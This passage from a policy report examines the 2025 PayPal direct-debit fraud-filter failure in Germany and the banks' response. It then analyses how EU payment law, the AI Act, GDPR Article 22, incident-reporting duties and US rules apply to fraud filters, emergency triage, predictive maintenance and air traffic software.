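It is also unclear how much of the problem was fraud. Criminals try to push fake debits through PayPal all the time, so some would get through without the filter even if nobody had noticed the gap. KPMG describes a scenario in which fraudsters discover the failure and submit debits in bulk, but calls it only conceivable. Hackers had also recently offered millions of supposed PayPal passwords for sale. Meyer (2025) considers their claims dubious, and stolen passwords would not explain why the filter stopped working.

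### The banks as a second layer

A second layer of fraud checks that looks adequate while the first is working may not be able to replace it. Suppose, using invented percentages, that PayPal stops 95% of fraudulent debits and the bank stops 40% of the rest. Of 1,000 fraudulent debits, 50 reach the bank and 30 get through. If PayPal's filter is off, all 1,000 reach the bank and 600 get through, 20 times as many. The bank also has to handle 400 correct alerts instead of 20, plus its usual false ones.

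The banks' own systems flagged the surge. TechRadar's *PayPal glitch triggers chaos as European banks freeze ‘billions’ in transactions* lists BayernLB, Helaba and DZ Bank among the banks that reportedly halted PayPal debits. But the warning came late. KPMG explains that banks' monitoring mostly looks for unusual behaviour by individual customers, and that staff at many banks do not review alerts at weekends. KPMG also dates the discovery later than the press did, with the full extent visible on Monday evening and analysis starting on Tuesday morning.

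According to KPMG, the banks lacked adequate rules for three warning signs: a jump in volume from one company, a series of debits with inconsistent mandate data, and extreme amounts in consumer payments. A fixed limit would be enough to detect the extreme amounts. A volume rule is less reliable. If PayPal's filter normally removes one debit in 100, switching it off adds only about 1% to the number the banks receive, which is easy to mistake for a busy weekend. A more dependable safeguard would be for PayPal to confirm with each batch that its checks had run, so that a bank could hold any batch without that confirmation.

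Once the banks understood the problem, they blocked all of PayPal's debits. This protected customers quickly, but like Bank of America's PIN rule, it could not separate legitimate payments from fraudulent ones. A bank could instead have released only small debits from customers who had often paid through PayPal before. It would have had to prepare that rule in advance, because a bank cannot easily write and test one on a Monday morning with millions of debits waiting.

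PayPal was better placed to contain the failure. Unlike a card payment, a direct debit can usually wait a few hours, so PayPal's system could have held every debit that had no result from the fraud check. Instead it sent them on, which engineers call failing open. The British flight plan software did the opposite and stopped completely, which caused serious disruption for passengers, but stopping would have done much less harm at PayPal.

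KPMG recommends duplicating critical checks so that a backup takes over when one fails. That would not help if the backup received the same faulty update, just as NATS's identical backup did not help in 2023.

### Who waited and who paid

The delay mainly affected merchants, who received money from legitimate purchases late, according to stol.it's *Panne bei PayPal*. The retailer Otto temporarily stopped accepting PayPal. Blocked money stayed in customers' bank accounts, and PayPal promised to reimburse legitimate merchant transactions in full (Particle.news' *PayPal Payments Disruption Eases in Germany After Banks Block Suspicious Direct Debits*).

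Some customers received notices of insufficient funds when their bank had in fact blocked the debit. Bank staff had to work through the backlog by hand. PayPal aimed to finish processing outstanding debits with the banks by 5 September and said it would refund wrongly charged fees, according to Particle.news' *PayPal Outage Fallout*. Customers had to keep enough money in their accounts for debits that could arrive almost two weeks late.

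PayPal also gave affected German users a €10 credit, according to Particle.news' *PayPal Credits Affected German Users €10 as Banks Flag Suspicious Debits*. PayPal's 5% figure allows for at most 1.75 million recipients, so the credits cost no more than €17.5 million. No public figure exists for how much criminals took or how much the delays cost merchants. Customers who noticed an unauthorised debit could reclaim it from their bank, which could recover the money through the direct debit scheme. Those who did not check their statements may have lost money without knowing it.

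### A Luxembourg company and German customers

PayPal's European company has a Luxembourg banking licence, so its main supervisor is Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF. Germany's regulator, BaFin, supervises many of the banks that had to deal with the debits but does not license PayPal. Rolfe's *European banks scramble after PayPal payment glitch sends billions* reports that both regulators learned of the incident promptly. The German finance ministry said on 27 August that BaFin was in contact with Luxembourg (Trade The News, *Reportedly German banks blocking PayPal payments worth in the double-digit billion range*, 2025). The savings banks also complained to Germany's central bank and the European Central Bank about PayPal's handling of the failure.

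By early December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have issued findings or a penalty over the failure. The CSSF does name companies it fines. In July 2026 it published *Administrative sanction of 2 March 2026 for non-compliance with professional obligations*, which reported a €12,000 fine on the payment firm PingPong for breaking money laundering rules. That notice appeared four months after the decision, so a decision on PayPal may have been made but not published, or may still be pending. The public still does not know what the faulty update changed, when PayPal noticed, or how many of the debits were unauthorised. By contrast, the East Palestine derailment and the NATS failure both led to detailed public reports.

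Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial companies to test changes to their systems and report major incidents to their supervisor. Those reports are confidential. The association of German public banks, VÖB (2026), wants DORA's reporting deadlines relaxed for incidents at weekends and on public holidays. Banks understandably dislike keeping staff on call to file reports, but PayPal's checks failed over a weekend, when an early warning would have been especially useful.

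### What EU payment law requires

The current rules come from a 2015 directive and technical standards that followed it. Parliament and national governments agreed in November 2025 to replace much of this with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU (2026) published the agreed text in April.

| | Current rules | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud monitoring | Payment companies must have it | The payer's bank must also check before paying, and the recipient's provider before releasing the money; a company that fails to check is liable for the payer's loss |
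| Unauthorised payment | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless the bank suspects the customer of fraud | Similar, with a limit of 15 business days for investigating suspicions |
| Scammer posing as the customer's bank | No general right to a refund if the customer approved the payment | Full refund if the customer promptly tells the bank and the police, except for fraud or gross negligence |
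| Blocked card or other means of payment | Tell the customer why, and unblock when the reason ends | Also review the block within two business days and offer free help from a person during business hours |

Under both sets of rules, a correct PIN or other authentication does not necessarily prove that the customer approved a payment. Bank of America's automatic denials would therefore have been hard to defend in Europe too.

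The new regulation is not yet law. Parliament's economic affairs committee has approved it by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is provisionally scheduled to vote on 14 December 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the main fraud rules should start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029 if the regulation is published in early 2027.

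If the new rules had applied in August 2025, they would have given the German banks a clearer claim against PayPal, assuming PayPal counted as the recipient's provider for these debits. A customer's bank would have had to refund a loss unless it could show that both it and PayPal had monitored the payment. If PayPal had not, the bank could then have recovered the money from PayPal. PayPal could hardly have relied on the exception for unforeseeable events beyond a company's control, because the fault was in its own update.

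The same rule gives banks a reason to block more. A bank that cannot prove that another company's filter was running may have to pay first and dispute liability later, so refusing the debits is safer. The two-day review probably would not have helped the merchants in this case, because it covers blocks on a customer's card or other means of payment, whereas the German banks had refused debits from one company. Payment companies are liable to their own customers for fees and interest caused by late payments, but any claim for lost business would depend on contracts and national law.

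VÖB objects to the wider liability, arguing that a bank should pay only if it was negligent or left available protections unused, because banks often cannot prevent the fraud. According to official figures cited in the consumer federation vzbv's *Empfehlungen für die Trilog-Verhandlungen über die Payment Services Regulation* (2025), consumers bear about 86% of losses. That is close to their share for credit transfers but more than double their 38% share for cards. VÖB's argument is strongest when a scammer deceives the customer outside the bank's systems, and weaker for PayPal's debits, which passed through the banks' own monitoring.

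The agreed text also requires companies to report how many refunds they refuse and why. The required statistics do not include wrongly blocked payments. Regulators will therefore see more of the harm from missed fraud and refused refunds, but may still not see how often filters block honest customers.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most consumers whom scammers trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving companies each pay half. The rule covers many kinds of scam, including fake investments and romance fraud, which the new EU refund right leaves out. It does not apply to direct debits, so it would not have covered a British version of the PayPal failure.

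Under the rule, a bank loses money when it lets a scam payment through. On a £4,000 transfer, the sending bank's half of a refund is £2,000. If holding the payment and phoning the customer costs £10, the bank saves money on average once the risk of a scam exceeds 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%. At that risk, 199 of every 200 payments the bank holds are legitimate. A bank with no duty to reimburse would protect only its reputation by making the call.

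For most customers, a phone call is a minor inconvenience if it stops a scam that could take their savings. A long hold is more serious, for instance for someone who has to complete a house purchase that day. Since late October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the instruction, rather than the end of the next business day. They must have reasonable grounds, tell the customer, and cover any interest or charges the delay causes. This gives them some reason to decide quickly, though a customer who loses the house could lose far more than the interest.

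## What the law covers and what it leaves out

Payment law mainly settles who bears a loss. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across industries, sets duties according to the harm an AI system could do. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules are for high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Of the four fields, only emergency triage clearly counts as high-risk.

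### Which software counts as AI

The Act defines AI as software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its introductory text excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Britain's flight plan software, Norfolk Southern's bearing alarms and Bank of America's PIN rule would therefore probably fall outside the Act, whatever harm they did.

Software can count as AI without learning from data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists types of AI for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The list includes expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. An arrival manager that searches for the best landing order might therefore qualify, although European Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some simple optimisation software.

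### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways in which a system can be high-risk:

- **The product route** covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.
- **The list route** covers specified uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services.

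A provider can exempt a listed system from high-risk status if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. According to the European Commission, adding a human approval step is not enough to avoid that status.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, though national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach. The draft predates the July amendment, so parts of it may change.

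### Later dates and older systems

Companies originally had to meet the high-risk rules from August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical specifications a company can follow to show that it complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The new dates apply even if the remaining standards are not ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

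A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the whole model line. If a company sells one unit of a triage device in July 2028, it can still sell identical units in 2035 without meeting the new duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. This deadline may apply to tools made for public hospitals.

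The exemption spares hospitals from replacing working equipment, but gives makers a reason to avoid changing old designs. Old versions can stay in use for years, as Epic's first sepsis model did. It is unclear whether retraining a tool on each new hospital's patients, as TriageGO's developers do, would count as a significant design change.

### Emergency triage

The list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, the assessment of emergency calls and the dispatch of ambulances. One of the European Commission's examples is software that prioritises patients in an emergency department. A tool like TriageGO would therefore be high-risk in the EU, even though a nurse confirms each triage level. It probably could not use the exemption for preparatory tasks, because using health data to predict a patient's risk of death is a form of profiling.

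If the tool is also a medical device that needs outside assessment, as software that informs treatment decisions usually does, the product route applies and the deadline is August 2028. Otherwise the provider has until December 2027 and checks its own compliance.

Software that schedules medical appointments is not high-risk, because the Commission does not consider it related to life-threatening emergencies. That is reasonable for a scheduling tool, but patients also report emergencies through routine channels, as Allan Hamilton did when he emailed his general practice. Software that sorts such messages by urgency falls between the Commission's two examples, and the draft does not settle whether it is high-risk.

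The European Commission classes a chatbot that assesses the urgency of mental health crises as high-risk. For a general health chatbot, the classification depends largely on the intended purpose, which the Commission looks for in the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. A disclaimer like the one for ChatGPT Health might therefore not keep a chatbot out of the high-risk class if the company's advertising contradicts it.

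A score that selects patients for extra care, like the American one that predicted cost, is not emergency triage. It could still be high-risk under a separate entry on eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare, but only if a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses it.

### Maintenance and safety components

Factory maintenance is not on the list. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission would apply it only to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

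Even in those sectors, the European Commission's draft places its two examples of predictive maintenance, for road infrastructure and gas pipelines, outside the high-risk category. The Commission reasons that the software is only a precaution and that other safety systems work without it. Yet the draft treats detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. These positions are compatible only if the other safety systems are independent and effective.

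The Commission advises considering whether a backup could prevent the harm, but a backup is not always independent, as NATS found in 2023. An operator might also buy monitoring software so that it can inspect less often, which would remove one of the safeguards that justified treating the software as low-risk.

The product route is more relevant for factories, and the July amendment narrowed it by clarifying what a safety component is. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, convenience or quality control does not qualify. But AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose.

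The European Commission illustrates this exception with AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance. Although the AI is meant to save energy, it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

BMW designed its conveyor monitoring to prevent stoppages, so the system could qualify only because of what might happen if it failed. Missing a fault that only stops the line would not be enough, but missing one that could drop a car body on a worker might be. The conveyor would also have to be a type of machine that requires outside assessment. Software that a factory adds to machines it already owns may not count as part of the product.

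The amendment also moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The change spares manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules, but the EU requires a consistent level of protection. Whether workers lose any protection will depend on how the Commission writes the new requirements.

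### Payments and air traffic

The list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except AI used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's typical example of the exception is software that spots forged identity documents or income statements. Card payment filters don't assess creditworthiness, so they would be outside the list even without the exception.

The Commission counts bank accounts and payment services as essential private services. AI that a bank uses to score a customer's creditworthiness before opening an account is high-risk, but AI that it uses to freeze the same account on suspicion of fraud is not. Yet the freeze may do more damage, since the customer's money is already in the account.

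The list also covers AI used on behalf of public authorities to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. A European bank that used AI to freeze benefit cards might fall under this entry, but it could argue that it was checking for card fraud, not deciding who was entitled to benefits.

The infrastructure entry lists road traffic but not air traffic, which the Act leaves to aviation law. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The July amendment extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The duty is looser than the one for machinery because it has no deadline and does not explicitly require a consistent level of protection. The practical loss is probably small because European aviation law already requires safety checks.

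### Is the list too narrow?

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview argues that most AI systems pose little or no risk. A closed list of covered uses spares the makers of those systems unnecessary work and lets companies check in advance whether the rules apply to them. The Commission can add uses that meet the Act's conditions without a new law. Other rules, such as those for aircraft and banks, already apply to much of what the list leaves out.

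Critics have focused on the exemption that lets providers judge whether their own systems are high-risk. In 2023 more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), asked legislators to remove it, because a company has an interest in deciding that its product is not. Legislators kept the exemption but barred it for systems that profile people, and required providers to document their reasoning and register the system. The European Union simplified the registration in 2026 but kept it.

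Classifying systems by purpose can also understate their risk. A fraud filter can seem low-risk because a single declined payment usually does little harm, but one bad rule can affect a great many customers, as happened at Bank of America. Aviation's own rules largely justify leaving air traffic off the list. Payment law is a weaker justification for leaving out fraud filters, because it deals mainly with the fraud they miss.

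### The right to contest an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about people whether or not the software is AI. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

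In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the agency could have avoided Article 22, and the lender might have been unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

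Declining a payment without human involvement is clearly an automated decision. One failed purchase probably does not affect the customer significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but a frozen account that stops someone paying rent probably does. The bank may argue that the law authorises automated fraud checks, in which case the safeguards come from that law and the GDPR's specific right to contest may not apply. The planned EU payment rules would help by requiring a quick review of blocks. Merchants that are companies have no rights under Article 22, even when their money is held for a long time.

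A triage level is harder to challenge because a nurse formally decides it. Following the SCHUFA judgment, a patient could argue that the nurse relied so heavily on the software that its score was the real decision. The argument would be stronger in a hospital that lets nurses change the suggested level by only one. But the judgment concerned credit, and applying it to triage would be new. If the argument succeeded, the hospital would also face stricter limits on automated decisions that use health data. Such decisions generally require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

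Even a clear right under the GDPR would do little for a patient in the waiting room, because organisations normally have a month to answer a request and the patient may not know their triage level or that software suggested it. Asking a nurse to look again is much more useful. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on listed high-risk systems, which could help a patient or family after an error. That right will not cover ordinary payment fraud filters.

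Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a rule that lets organisations make solely automated decisions on most of the usual legal grounds for processing personal data. A bank, for example, no longer has to show that such a decision is necessary for a contract. It must still tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the rule might still apply when a nurse accepts every suggestion without looking.

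### Who has to report a failure

Aviation has the broadest reporting duties. Under a 2014 EU regulation, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report listed safety events within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The regulation also protects people from punishment when they report honest mistakes. Reportable events include serious failures of air traffic data systems, but not a landing order that only wastes fuel.

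Makers of medical devices in the EU must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner if someone dies. EU law requires governments to encourage reports from hospitals and patients, and some countries require hospitals to report. A maker can report a triage error only if it learns of it. The AI Act will also require device makers to report breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination. Providers of high-risk triage tools that are not medical devices will have to report serious harm under the Act itself.

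No equivalent general duty covers maintenance software. Employers report serious injuries, but their reports need not mention a wrong forecast. The planned machinery rules are expected to introduce incident reporting for high-risk AI safety components, but would still leave out most software that only predicts stoppages.

Financial companies must report major technical incidents to their supervisors. But a fraud filter with a badly chosen threshold can block thousands of honest customers while working as designed, so the bank may have no incident to report.

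The table summarises the EU position, including AI Act duties that have not yet started.

| Field | AI Act classification | Approval before use | Incident reporting | Right to contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | High-risk | Outside assessment for most medical devices; otherwise the provider checks itself | Makers report serious incidents; hospital duties vary by country | Uncertain if a nurse decides, and too slow in an emergency |
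| Predictive maintenance | Usually not high-risk, unless a safety component | Outside assessment for some machinery; none for most monitoring software | Injuries, but not forecasting errors | None, because the decision concerns a machine |
| Air traffic sequencing | Left to aviation law | Provider assesses safety; supervisor may review | Mandatory for listed safety events | None for passengers |
| Payment fraud detection | Not high-risk | No approval of the filter, but companies must test system changes | Major technical incidents, but not individual wrongful blocks | Possible for a serious automated block, with exceptions |

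### The position in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act or Article 22. Instead, separate federal rules cover medical devices, air traffic, workplace safety and disputed transfers. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but that duty generally does not cover a purchase declined at the till.

Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care, though in an emergency they can do so afterwards. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, although an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

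From January 2027, California will require many businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions about healthcare and financial services. People will also be able to ask how the technology was used and, in many cases, opt out. But California's privacy law exempts most patient records and customer data covered by federal health and financial privacy laws, so the new rules will not apply to many hospital triage scores and bank fraud filters.
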